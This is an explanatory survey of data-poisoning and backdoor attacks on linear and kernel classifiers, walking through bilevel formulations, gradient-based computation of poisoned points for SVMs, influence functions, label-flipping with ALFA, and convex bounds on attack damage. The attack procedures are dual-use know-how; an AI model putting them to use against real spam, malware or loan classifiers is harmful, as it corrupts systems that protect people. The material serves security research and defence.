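# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on linear and kernel classifiers

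## What are convex learners, and what do attackers want from them?

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes, such as an email to spam or legitimate mail, or a file to malware or harmless software. Machine-learning classifiers learn their rule from examples, the training data, so anyone who can tamper with the examples can change the rule. This is called data poisoning. In the simplest case, the attacker wants the classifier to make more mistakes. In a backdoor attack, the classifier works normally except on inputs that contain a particular pattern, the trigger, for which it gives the answer the attacker chose.

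Most recent work on poisoning concerns neural networks. Linear and kernel classifiers are an older and simpler family that includes support vector machines (SVMs), logistic regression and ridge classifiers. Training them is a much simpler mathematical problem, and one can usually tell from the data exactly which model will result. This helps attackers work out in advance what a bad example will do, and it may also help defenders who try to put a limit on the damage.

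### Training as minimisation

Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b from an input x, which is a list of numbers, and predicts the sign of the score. Training means choosing the weights w and the offset b to fit n labelled examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the common recipe: add up a loss over the examples, add a penalty on the complexity of the model, and take the parameters with the smallest total. If the penalty is the squared length of the weights (an L2 penalty), the quantity to minimise is

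(1/n) Σ ℓ(mᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖², with mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b).

The margin of example i, mᵢ, is positive when the classifier gets the example right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side. The strength of the penalty, or regularisation, is λ. *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, matches each of three losses to a familiar classifier.

| Classifier | Loss ℓ(m) | Rate at which the loss falls, −ℓ′(m) |
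|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | hinge: max(0, 1 − m) | 1 below m = 1, 0 above it |
| Logistic regression | logistic: log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1/(1 + e^m), always between 0 and 1 |
| Ridge classifier | squared: (1 − m)² | 2(1 − m), with no upper limit |

All three losses and the penalty are convex, so their sum is convex too. As Burges and Crisp explain in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution*, any minimum that an algorithm finds is therefore a global one, and if there are several, every point on the line segment between two of them is also a minimum. If the function is strictly convex, meaning that it has no flat stretches, there is only one minimum. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and two training runs on the same data can end with different parameters.

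The L2 penalty is strictly convex in w, so the weights are unique for all three classifiers. The offset b is not penalised, but the logistic and squared losses are strictly convex, which makes b unique as well (for logistic regression, as long as the data contain both classes). The hinge loss is piecewise linear, so b can sometimes vary without changing the objective. In a two-point example from Burges and Crisp, x = 1 has label +1 and x = −1 has label −1. They use the usual SVM convention, in which a constant C multiplies the losses and the penalty has a fixed coefficient; in the notation above C = 1/(nλ), so a larger C means weaker regularisation. When C is below 1/2, w = 2C and any b between −(1 − 2C) and 1 − 2C is equally good. Such ties are rare because, with the same C for every example, they require equal numbers of support vectors (defined below) from the two classes. For nearly all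 purposes, an attacker can therefore treat the trained model as a function of the training set.

### Dual weights, optimality conditions and kernels

At the minimum the gradient with respect to w is zero. Writing that out gives

w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with αᵢ = −ℓ′(mᵢ)/(nλ).

The trained weight vector is thus a weighted sum of the training inputs, and αᵢ is the dual weight of example i. For an SVM the dual weights lie between 0 and C, and the examples fall into groups according to their margins:

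- αᵢ = 0 requires mᵢ ≥ 1: the example is comfortably on the right side.
- 0 < αᵢ < C requires mᵢ = 1.
- αᵢ = C requires mᵢ ≤ 1: the example is too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

The offset gives one further equation, Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0. Together these are the optimality conditions, or KKT conditions after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. Examples with a non-zero dual weight are the support vectors. Removing any one of the other examples leaves the classifier unchanged, so a poisoned point among them doesn't help the attacker. In logistic regression every point has some influence, because the logistic loss never stops falling as the margin grows.

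One added point contributes αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ to the weights. The hinge and logistic losses cap αᵢ, but the squared loss does not. None of the three losses caps the length of xᵢ.

Substituting the sum for w into the score gives f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x) + b, where the inputs appear only in dot products. A kernel classifier replaces the dot product with another similarity function k(xᵢ, x) that equals a dot product after some transformation φ of the inputs. Training stays convex and the classifier is still linear in the transformed space, but its boundary in the original space can curve. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) point out in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that one needs to know only the kernel function, not φ itself.

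The kernel affects how much influence a distant poisoned point can have. The popular RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²/2), equals 1 when two points coincide and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, so a very distant poisoned point adds almost nothing to the scores of ordinary inputs. Under the linear kernel, the similarity can grow without limit. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) searched for harmful points and found that the linear kernel's error surface was unbounded, so they had to restrict the size of the points by hand.

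### Where these models are in use

In 2014, Biggio, Corona and colleagues counted SVMs among the most successful techniques for spam filtering, malware detection and network intrusion detection. Security researchers are still interested in such models. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes a study of poisoning attacks on malware classifiers, including SVMs, that used data on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) justify studying linear models by arguing that they still perform well on many tasks. These examples come from research, however, and don't establish how many commercial filters use such models today.

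Linear and kernel classifiers can also serve as the last layer of a neural network. A developer who lacks the data to train a whole network can download a trained one, freeze it, and use it to turn each image or text into a list of features, then train a small classifier on those features. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, treats this as one of the standard settings for an attack. Training a linear or kernel classifier on the frozen network's features is a convex problem, so everything above applies to it. The features are harder for an attacker to control, however, because the attacker edits an image and the network computes the features from it.

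### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by their aim. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the error on ordinary test inputs. NIST observes that routine monitoring of accuracy usually reveals it. Targeted poisoning changes the predictions on one or a few chosen inputs without affecting the others. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who corrupts the training data so that the model approves that one loan. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who takes the words of a future advertisement, rearranges them into harmless messages and sends those first. A filter that ignores word order learns to treat the words as harmless and lets the advertisement through.

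A backdoor attack differs in that the attacker acts twice, first on the training data and later by adding the trigger to an input when the model is in use. The trigger is meant to be reusable on many inputs, including ones that did not exist when the model was trained. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger stays high, so testing on clean data does not reveal the attack.

The security literature often labels these aims "availability" (the indiscriminate kind) and "integrity" (the other two). The meanings of these terms have shifted somewhat. For Barreno and colleagues, an availability attack usually caused false alarms, such as legitimate mail in the spam folder, and an integrity attack let something harmful through.

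The attacker may add new points, change the features of existing ones, or flip labels. Adding points is often the realistic option. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov remark that an outsider can rarely edit a company's database but can easily contribute to it, for instance by sending malware to the decoy machines that collect samples. Control over labels varies. Someone who uploads a file to a threat-intelligence service chooses the file, but antivirus software assigns the label. An attack under that restriction is called a clean-label attack. Gupta and colleagues instead assume an attacker who can corrupt only labels, because labels often come from outside sources and commonly contain errors. The budget is usually a poisoning fraction ε, the share of the training set that the attacker controls. In a smaller line of work, the attacker can alter every example, each by a tiny amount.

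Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries. Grey-box attacks lie in between: an attacker without the real training set may collect a similar one, train a stand-in model on it, and hope that poison designed for the stand-in also works on the original. These categories don't specify whether the attacker also knows the test data, a distinction drawn in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022). An attack tuned to the test data will look stronger than it would be in practice. Most results on convex learners assume a white-box attacker, which is a sensible worst case for judging a defence but can overstate how well an attack would work in practice.

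### The attack as a bilevel problem

Goal, means and knowledge fit into one formula. Let D be the clean data, P the poisoned points, and Δ the set of points that the attacker is able to supply. Let V be a sample of ordinary labelled inputs on which the attacker can measure the outcome. Indiscriminate poisoning is then the problem

maximise over P in Δ: loss on V of the model θ*(P),
where θ*(P) minimises the training objective on D and P together.

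This is a bilevel problem, one optimisation inside another. For a targeted attack, Cinà and colleagues keep the inner problem and change the outer one. The attacker minimises the loss on V, so that the model still appears to work normally, plus the loss on the target inputs paired with the labels the attacker wants. For a backdoor, the second term is the loss on inputs that carry the trigger, again paired with the attacker's labels.

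Convexity simplifies only the inner problem. The optimality conditions describe the trained model θ*(P) exactly, so the attacker can replace the inner minimisation with equations. The outer problem is generally not convex, as a small example shows.

Ten clean points lie at x = +1 or x = −1, each with y = x. Fit a line y = wx by least squares, with no intercept and no penalty. The slope is Σxy/Σx² = 10/10 = 1, and the sign of wx gives every point its correct class. Now the attacker adds one point (u, v). The slope becomes

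w = (10 + uv)/(10 + u²).

That formula is the full solution to the inner problem. Adding the point (4, −4) gives w = −6/26, or about −0.23. This one point in eleven makes the slope negative, so the classifier gets all ten clean points wrong.

The attack still works if the data pipeline rejects −4 because it is not a class label. With the label restricted to −1, the fitted slope is (10 − u)/(10 + u²), which is negative for every u above 10, so the attacker needs a larger input but still only one. The same attack works on the SVM and logistic regression. At w = 0 every margin is zero and the L2 penalty has zero slope, so the training objective has slope ℓ′(0)·Σyᵢxᵢ/n. Because ℓ′(0) is negative for all three losses in the table, this slope is positive when Σyᵢxᵢ is negative, and convexity then puts the minimum at a negative w. In this one-dimensional setting, the SVM and logistic regression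 therefore reverse under exactly the same condition as least squares, that Σyᵢxᵢ is negative, and no value of λ prevents it.

If inputs are instead limited to length 1 and labels to ±1, the worst single point is (1, −1), a clean point with its label flipped. It lowers the slope only to 9/11, about 0.82, which changes no predictions. Ten such points bring the slope to zero, and reversing it takes eleven, more than half of the training set. Without the size limits, one point is enough to reverse it. A poisoning fraction therefore means little unless we also know how large the poisoned points may be. The harm possible under a given limit depends on the dataset.

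The example also shows that success in the outer problem can depend on where the attacker starts, even when the learner's own problem is very simple. Suppose the label is −1 and the attacker keeps moving u in whichever direction lowers the slope. From u = 1, the point moves right, passes u = 10, and stops near u = 20.5 with the classifier reversed. From u = −1, the point moves left forever, and the slope falls towards zero without crossing it, so the attack fails.

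### Origins before 2011

In 1993, as Barreno and colleagues recount, Kearns and Li proved that an attacker who controls a share e/(1 + e) of the training examples can in general stop a learner from reaching error rate e. For a 10% error rate, that is about 9% of the data. Practical attacks followed in 2006, against systems that generated signatures for computer worms, and others soon targeted simple anomaly detectors, which flag network traffic that departs from a learned norm. The best-known early case is *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), in which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word separately and so is not a convex learner as defined here. They sent spam stuffed with dictionary words, which taught the filter to associate ordinary vocabulary with spam, and 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made it useless.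 The attack emails were long; at 2% of the messages, they held more than six times as many words as all the clean mail. A second, "focused" attack made the filter block one particular message. This was targeted poisoning, although Cinà and colleagues date the targeted kind only from 2017.

These early attacks exploited weaknesses of particular systems and had no common mathematical form. That changed for SVMs in 2012, when Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used the SVM's optimality conditions to calculate which direction to move a poisoned point.

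## How does an attacker compute damaging training points?

To place a poisoned point well, an attacker needs to know how the trained model will change when the point moves slightly. In the one-dimensional least-squares example, the attacker can differentiate the explicit formula for the slope. SVMs and logistic regression have no such formula, but their optimality conditions hold both before and after the move, so the attacker can find the change by differentiating those conditions.

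The ten clean points at x = ±1 show how this works. With one added point (u, v), the least-squares slope w satisfies

w(10 + u²) − (10 + uv) = 0.

When u changes, w must change too, or the left side would no longer be zero. Differentiating with respect to u gives w′(10 + u²) + 2uw − v = 0, so

w′ = (v − 2uw)/(10 + u²).

At the flipped point (1, −1), training gives w = 9/11, and w′ is about −0.24. Moving the point to the right therefore lowers the slope, as the attacker wants. Calculating w′ requires only the current value of w, which comes from ordinary training. The standard gradient attacks on convex learners use this technique, called implicit differentiation.

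### The gradient for a support vector machine

Biggio and colleagues worked it out for the SVM in 2012. Their attacker adds one point xₚ with a fixed label yₚ and tries to maximise the total hinge loss on the sample V, here a validation set of inputs xᵥ with labels yᵥ that the learner doesn't train on,

L(xₚ) = Σᵥ max(0, 1 − yᵥ f(xᵥ)),

where f is the score of the SVM trained on the clean data plus xₚ. The error rate would make a poor objective, because it moves in jumps and its slope is zero almost everywhere. The hinge loss has a useful slope, and in the authors' two-dimensional tests it followed the error rate closely.

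In terms of the dual weights, the score is

f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ k(xⱼ, x) + αₚ yₚ k(xₚ, x) + b.

Moving the poisoning point xₚ can change the classifier's score at x through the kernel value k(xₚ, x), the dual weights and the offset. The change in the kernel value is easy to compute because the attacker knows the kernel function. The changes in the dual weights and the offset follow from the optimality conditions.

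Most dual weights don't react to a small move: a weight of 0 or C stays put unless the point's margin is exactly 1. The poisoned point usually has αₚ = C, since it carries the wrong label for its position. That leaves the points exactly on the margin; call this set S. Each of them must keep a score equal to its label, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and the weights together must still satisfy Σ αⱼ yⱼ = 0. Let a prime stand for the derivative with respect to one coordinate of xₚ. Differentiating these conditions gives

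Σⱼ yⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) αⱼ′ + b′ = −αₚ yₚ k′(xₚ, xᵢ) for every i in S,
Σⱼ yⱼ αⱼ′ = 0,

with both sums running over S. If five points lie on the margin, these are six linear equations in six unknowns. The coefficients on the left are the same whichever coordinate moves, so inverting one matrix is enough for every pixel of an image. Putting the solution back into the loss yields the gradient:

L′ = −Σᵥ yᵥ [ Σⱼ yⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵥ) αⱼ′ + b′ + αₚ yₚ k′(xₚ, xᵥ) ],

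where the outer sum covers only validation points with a positive loss.

Every term is proportional to αₚ. If the SVM classifies the poisoned point comfortably, αₚ is zero, the gradient vanishes and the attacker learns nothing about where to go. This is why the procedure starts from a mislabelled point:

1. Copy a point from the class under attack, flip its label and add it to the training set.
2. Train the SVM, solve the linear system and compute the gradient on the validation set.
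3. Move the point a small fixed distance along the gradient.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the validation loss stops rising.

The gradient depends on the position of xₚ only through derivatives of the kernel. The derivative of k(xₚ, xᵢ) is xᵢ for the linear kernel and γ k(xₚ, xᵢ)(xᵢ − xₚ) for the RBF kernel. Neither involves the transformation φ, so the attacker can adjust the pixels of an image even when the classifier is linear only in the transformed space. Earlier attacks on kernel methods constructed their harmful points in that space, and the attacker had no practical way to find real inputs that matched them. Because the RBF derivative contains the factor k(xₚ, xᵢ), the gradient is almost zero for a point that starts far from the data.

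The linear system holds only while S and the other two groups keep the same members. Once a dual weight reaches 0 or C, or a correctly classified point outside the margin ends up on it, different equations apply and the gradient can jump. Biggio and colleagues had no efficient way to compute how far a point could move before this happened, so they took many tiny steps and updated the previous SVM solution after each one instead of training from scratch.

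With few features, the fixed sets can make the gradient zero. A linear SVM on d features has d + 1 parameters, and d + 1 margin points in general position determine all of them. Moving the poisoned point then changes the dual weights but not the boundary, until one of the weights reaches its limit. High-dimensional data with few examples are much easier to attack in this respect.

### One poisoned image among a hundred

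Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 28 × 28 pixels, giving 784 features. They trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0, using 100 training images for each pair and 500 validation images. Adding a single image to the training set raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

Flipping a label causes only part of the damage. The error was much lower at the first step, when the added image was an ordinary digit with the wrong label, and it rose as gradient steps changed the image. In the first pair, for example, the poisoned image began as a 7 labeled 1, and its lower stroke visibly straightened until it looked more like a 1.

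One image in 101 is a very small poisoning fraction for so large an effect, but the training set is also very small. It has fewer images than each image has pixels, so there are many directions in which the clean data hardly constrain the classifier. The figures come from example runs. In repeated attacks on random samples, with more images added, the error rose steadily with the share of poison but varied a lot from run to run. The experiment is good evidence that the gradient finds harmful points, but it gives little idea of what one image could do to a training set of tens of thousands.

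The attack is also easier because it assumes that the attacker chooses the label and that every pattern of pixels is a legitimate image. In spam filtering, by contrast, an attacker who has computed the ideal word counts must still write an email that has them. Biggio and colleagues left open how to turn computed feature values back into real objects.

### Influence functions

Statisticians had been using much the same derivative since the 1970s, to find out which observations a fitted model depends on most. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into modern machine learning. Let R(θ) be the training objective with its minimum at θ̂, and give one training point z a little extra weight δ. The new minimum satisfies

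∇R(θ) + δ ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to δ, at δ = 0, gives H θ′ + ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore

θ′ = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

This is the influence function. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, and it measures how sharply R, computed over the whole training set, rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying θ′ by the gradient of the loss on a test input gives the effect on that loss. Setting δ = 1/n approximates adding a point, and δ = −1/n approximates removing one.

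For logistic regression, the formula gives a point a strong influence if the model fits it badly, because its loss gradient is then large. A point also has a strong influence if it pulls the parameters in a direction in which the other data vary little, because the curvature given by H is small in that direction. A well-designed poisoned point has both properties.

To find the effect of moving a training point, one replaces ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) with its derivative with respect to the input. Koh and Liang note that for continuous inputs the resulting attack is equivalent to the 2012 SVM attack. The SVM attack uses the linear system over the margin points in place of the H⁻¹ used for a smooth loss.

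They checked the estimate against actual retraining, using logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits with 55,000 training images. For a test image that the model misclassified, they removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retrained. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

The hinge loss is straight on either side of its corner, so its second derivative doesn't show how close a support vector is to the corner. As a result, influence functions computed directly from the hinge loss badly overestimated the effect of removing a point. Koh and Liang replaced the corner with a narrow curve when computing influence, but kept the weights of the original SVM. With the curve, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95 on a task separating 1s from 7s. The attack by Biggio and colleagues instead tracks exactly which points sit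 on the corner.

Koh and Liang also used influence functions for targeted poisoning. They froze all but the last layer of Inception v3, an image-recognition network, and trained a logistic regression on its features to tell dogs from fish, with 900 images of each. The classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of these 591, they tried to flip the prediction by altering training images, retraining after every step. Altering one training image flipped 57% of the predictions, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

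The alterations were invisible and smaller than the rounding error of an 8-bit image, so an attacker would need some way to supply the data at higher precision than an ordinary image file can store. The frozen network amplified the alterations. In its feature space, an altered image moved about as far as a typical training image lies from the centre of its class, so the attack might be detectable there. Koh and Liang expected such attacks to become harder as the training set grows.

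### When the influence estimate fails

The influence function is a linear approximation. It holds H fixed as the new point goes from no weight to full weight, although the point adds curvature of its own. In the ten-point example, the clean slope is 1, and adding (4, −4) changes it by −1.23, but the influence function predicts −3.2. Removing the point from the poisoned model changes the slope by +1.23, but the prediction is only +0.47. Both predictions are off by a factor of 2.6 because the poisoned point raises Σx² from 10 to 26. An attacker who relies on the estimate will therefore overestimate the effect of adding this point, while an auditor will underestimate the effect of removing it.

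A second problem is that a group's predicted effect on a test input is just the sum of its members' separate effects. In a tight cluster of poisoned points, removing any single point changes little because the others remain. All of the points can therefore look harmless, even though removing the whole cluster may change the model a great deal.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured how far off influence function estimates are when groups of points are removed. They trained logistic regression on five datasets, including spam and hospital readmissions, and removed 1,700 groups of points per dataset, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They chose groups that were likely to make the estimates inaccurate, such as clusters and points that all pushed a test prediction the same way. The sizes of the predicted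 effects were often far off, but their order was nearly right, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The estimates were usually too small for removals, and Koh and colleagues observe that they become too large when points are added instead.

The estimate did not reliably understate the change in loss in one case, when removing a group lowers the test loss. Removing successful poison lowers the test loss, so an auditor can't treat the estimate as a lower bound on the harm.

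A more accurate method is a single Newton step, which keeps the old gradient but recomputes H for the altered training set. In the ten-point example, this divides −3.2 by 2.6 and gives the exact answer, as it always does for squared loss. It was also much closer than the influence function in most of the logistic regression tests. However, it takes more computation because each group needs its own matrix, whereas the influence function reuses one.

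The high rank correlations are not guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the influence function and the Newton step disagree even about the direction of the change. Their proofs that the two stay close cover only special cases. For example, when several copies of one point are removed, the Newton estimate is between 1 and 1 + σ/λ times the influence estimate, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the unregularised Hessian. Stronger regularisation (a larger λ) therefore makes influence functions more trustworthy, but λ was small compared with σ in the experiments, so this bound can't explain why influence functions did so well.

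*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) has since settled part of this. Earlier error bounds required strong curvature everywhere and became too loose as the number of parameters or removed points grew. The new analysis requires strong curvature only near the first Newton step. For logistic regression on Gaussian inputs, its upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors and show when the Newton step is much more accurate than the influence function.

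### Steering the model towards a chosen target

The 2012 attack only tries to raise the error. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, let the attacker choose a particular model and ask for the cheapest change to the data that produces it. The idea comes from machine teaching, in which a teacher designs the best lesson for a student whose way of learning the teacher knows. Here the attacker is the teacher. If X₀ holds the original inputs, X the altered ones and w* the weights the attacker would like to see, the attacker minimises

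½‖w(X) − w*‖² + (c/2)‖X − X₀‖².

The first term is the attacker's risk, the second is the attacker's effort, and c sets the balance between them. The gradient again comes from the optimality conditions. For the SVM, Mei and Zhu simplify the gradient by holding the dual weights fixed as the inputs change. This is exact only if every support vector's dual weight is at its upper limit C; otherwise the calculation should also include the linear system for the margin points.

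In the SVM experiment, the attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only factor that determines a wine's quality. On data from 1,600 wines with 11 measurements each, the attack reached this target with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method that moved each wine's data point separately. In the logistic regression experiment, the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit". On 4,601 emails, this took an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word's count from every email.

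These attacks do reduce the effort required, but they still make large changes to the data. With c = 0.1, an effort of 370 means that the squared changes to the wine data add up to 7,400, while the sum of squares of the whole standardised dataset is 17,600. An attacker who can change that much data is very different from an outsider who adds a few points. The experiments are more useful for showing that one method can handle many goals and many convex learners than for modelling such an outsider.

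A third experiment, on ordinary linear regression, shows how much the definition of effort matters. The data are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The fitted line falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to make it flat. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack alters almost every year a little. The formula for a least-squares slope gives a largest change of about 5 days, at either end of the century. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters only the final year, by about 170 days. A defender who looks for outliers would spot the second attack at once but probably miss the first.

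### Attacks on feature selection

Some linear models also select features during training. The lasso adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty) to the squared loss, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The elastic net combines the L1 penalty with ridge regression's squared penalty. An attacker may want to corrupt the choice of features as well as the predictions.

The absolute-value penalty has no defined slope at a zero weight, which complicates computing the gradient. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) found in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* that the optimality conditions solve this problem too. The penalty's slope at zero could be anything between −1 and 1, but at the minimum it must exactly balance the slope of the loss, which fixes its value. The rest of the attack works as before, with squared loss in place of hinge loss.

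They tested it on software that detects malicious PDF files by counting 114 keywords. They capped each count at 20, because an attacker free to add any number of keywords could otherwise have influenced training without limit. Results were averaged over five random draws of 300 training files and 5,000 test files. Adding 75 poisoned files, 20% of the resulting training set, raised the lasso's error from 2% to about 20%. Ridge and the elastic net did slightly better. Adding copies of real files with flipped labels did much less damage.

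The choice of features was more fragile. Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 features with the largest weights before and after the attack, using an index that equals 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance, which is about eight features when choosing 30 out of 114. For the lasso, a poisoning fraction below 5% brought the index close to 0. Ridge was the most stable, perhaps because it spreads its weight over more features, so a single training point affects their ranking less.

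Xiao and colleagues show that poison can change which features a sparse model selects, which matters to anyone who reads the model for an explanation of what makes a file malicious. They also conclude that an attacker can control the selection almost at will, but their experiment doesn't establish this because they never tried to get a particular feature selected.

The attack worked about equally well when the attacker lacked the real training data and used a different sample of 300 files from the same source. This makes the attack more practical, but the result doesn't hold for every learning problem. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that in some lasso problems, a few poisoned points can add one "unstable" feature to the selection, but which feature is unstable depends on the particular training sample. An attacker who sees the training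 data can find this feature, while one who doesn't will almost certainly fail.

### Flipping labels

All the attacks described so far change continuous values. A label in a two-class problem is either +1 or −1, so the attacker cannot use a gradient to adjust it in small steps. The attacker has to choose which labels to flip, and the effect of each flip depends on which others are flipped.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov made a first attempt on SVMs in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), using rules of thumb to choose which labels to flip. A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert treated the choice as an optimisation problem in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. Their method, ALFA, looks for flipped labels that the original classifier fits badly but a retrained classifier would fit well. Such flips are likely to move the decision boundary a long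 way.

ALFA lists every training point twice, once with each label, and gives each copy a weight between 0 and 1, with the two weights adding up to 1. It then alternates between two easy problems. With the weights fixed, it trains an SVM on the weighted copies. With the SVM fixed, it shifts as much weight as the budget allows to the flipped copies whose loss has fallen most compared with the original classifier. The first pass picks the points furthest on the correct side of the boundary, and later passes account for how the SVM changes. After five to ten rounds, ALFA flips the labels of the points whose flipped copies have the largest weights.

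On artificial data with 100 training points and 20 flipped labels, ALFA raised the error of a linear SVM from 1.8% to 21.8%. Random flips raised it only to 1.9%, and flipping the labels of the points furthest from the boundary raised it to 9.5%. For an SVM with an RBF kernel, ALFA raised the error from 3.2% to 32.4%.

Xiao and colleagues then asked what share of the labels an attacker must flip to bring the error to 50%, the level of guessing. These are the results for five of their ten real datasets, with 200 training points each:

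| Dataset | Linear: random | Linear: furthest | Linear: ALFA | RBF: random | RBF: furthest | RBF: ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7% | 27.1% | 29.8% | 31.5% | 18.8% | 12.0% |
| acoustic | 41.5% | 18.8% | 17.3% | 16.3% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| covtype | 37.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| dna | 42.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
| letter | 40.2% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |

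With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. With the linear kernel, flipping the furthest points took fewer flips than ALFA on four of the ten, and random flipping took the fewest on dna, although the paper's summary credits ALFA with fewer flips for both kernels. For a linear SVM, a simple rule is therefore often about as good as the optimisation.

The RBF classifiers look much easier to damage. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the kernel spreads the points out so thinly that each label controls its own neighbourhood. If so, more data should help, and on covtype the share of labels ALFA had to flip did rise, from 1.4% with 100 training points to 3.9% with 300. For the linear kernel, the share stayed roughly constant. The lowest figures somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because the RBF classifier on covtype already misclassified more than a third of its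 test inputs before any labels were flipped.

Because ALFA solves a relaxed version of the problem, its flips are not guaranteed to be the best ones. Xiao and colleagues tried to find the best flips by checking every way of flipping 20 labels out of 300, more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, but stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. ALFA takes about three seconds on a training set of that size.

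## How hard is it to find the best possible attack?

Gradient attacks and ALFA find harmful training points, but neither comes with a proof that those points are the most harmful possible. Gupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given number of label flips can change a prediction is NP-complete, so there is good reason not to expect a fast method that always provides such a proof for label flips. When the attacker chooses continuous feature values, the obstacle is that the outer problem is non-convex.

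The equation for the slope in the ten-point example shows where the non-convexity comes from:

w(10 + u²) − (10 + uv) = 0.

The learner knows u and v, so this is a linear equation in w with one solution. The attacker must also choose u, which makes wu² a product of two unknowns. The pairs (u, w) that satisfy the equation form a curve, and the midpoint between two points on a curve is usually off the curve. For example, (2, ½) and (½, 2) both satisfy the simpler equation uw = 1, but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), uw is about 1.56. The same difficulty arises with every convex learner, because the features of a poisoned point multiply the weights that they help to determine.

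A search that only takes improving steps can therefore get stuck, as it does in this example when it starts at u = −1. Proving that an attack is the best possible requires an upper bound on the damage any attack can do, including attacks the search never tried.

### Logistic regression with only products left

Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, tried to compute such bounds. Their attacker adds q points, with labels fixed in advance and split evenly between the classes, and chooses each feature value from the range 0 to 1 to maximise the total logistic loss on the n clean training points. The learner minimises the summed loss plus λ‖w‖². The offset is treated as the weight of a constant feature, so a point's margin is m = y(w·x).

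The first step is to replace training with the condition that the gradient is zero:

2λw = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with αᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)),

where the sum covers clean and poisoned points. Apart from scale, the αᵢ are the dual weights introduced earlier. Exactly one w satisfies this condition, so the attacker's problem stays the same. Two obstacles remain. Each α depends on its margin through an S-shaped curve, and the poisoned points bring in products of unknowns.

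The convex conjugate of the loss removes the S-shaped curves. Here it is the function c(α) = α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α), and for any margin m and any α between 0 and 1,

log(1 + e^(−m)) + c(α) + αm ≥ 0.

The left side is never negative, and it is zero only when α has its correct value, 1/(1 + e^m). At m = 0, for example, it is zero for α = 0.5 and about 0.19 for α = 0.2. The solver can therefore choose the αs freely, as long as the left sides add up to no more than zero, because this forces each left side to be zero and each α to be correct.

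The terms αm are still products of unknowns. But taking the dot product of the gradient condition with w gives Σ αᵢmᵢ = 2λ‖w‖², and the requirement becomes

Σ [log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + c(αᵢ)] + 2λ‖w‖² ≤ 0.

This is a single convex inequality. The same substitution turns the attacker's objective into a concave function, which is the convenient shape for maximisation.

The gradient condition still contains the product αₖxₖ for each poisoned point k. Moreira Costa and colleagues treat this product as a new variable, hₖ = αₖxₖ, which makes the condition linear. The limits on the features become 0 ≤ hₖ ≤ αₖ in every coordinate, and dividing hₖ by αₖ recovers the poisoned input. What remains is the link between a poisoned point's margin and its features. Multiplied by αₖ, it reads

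αₖmₖ = yₖ(w·hₖ).

Both sides contain products of unknowns, which are the only non-convex part of the problem. The clean points add no such products, however many there are.

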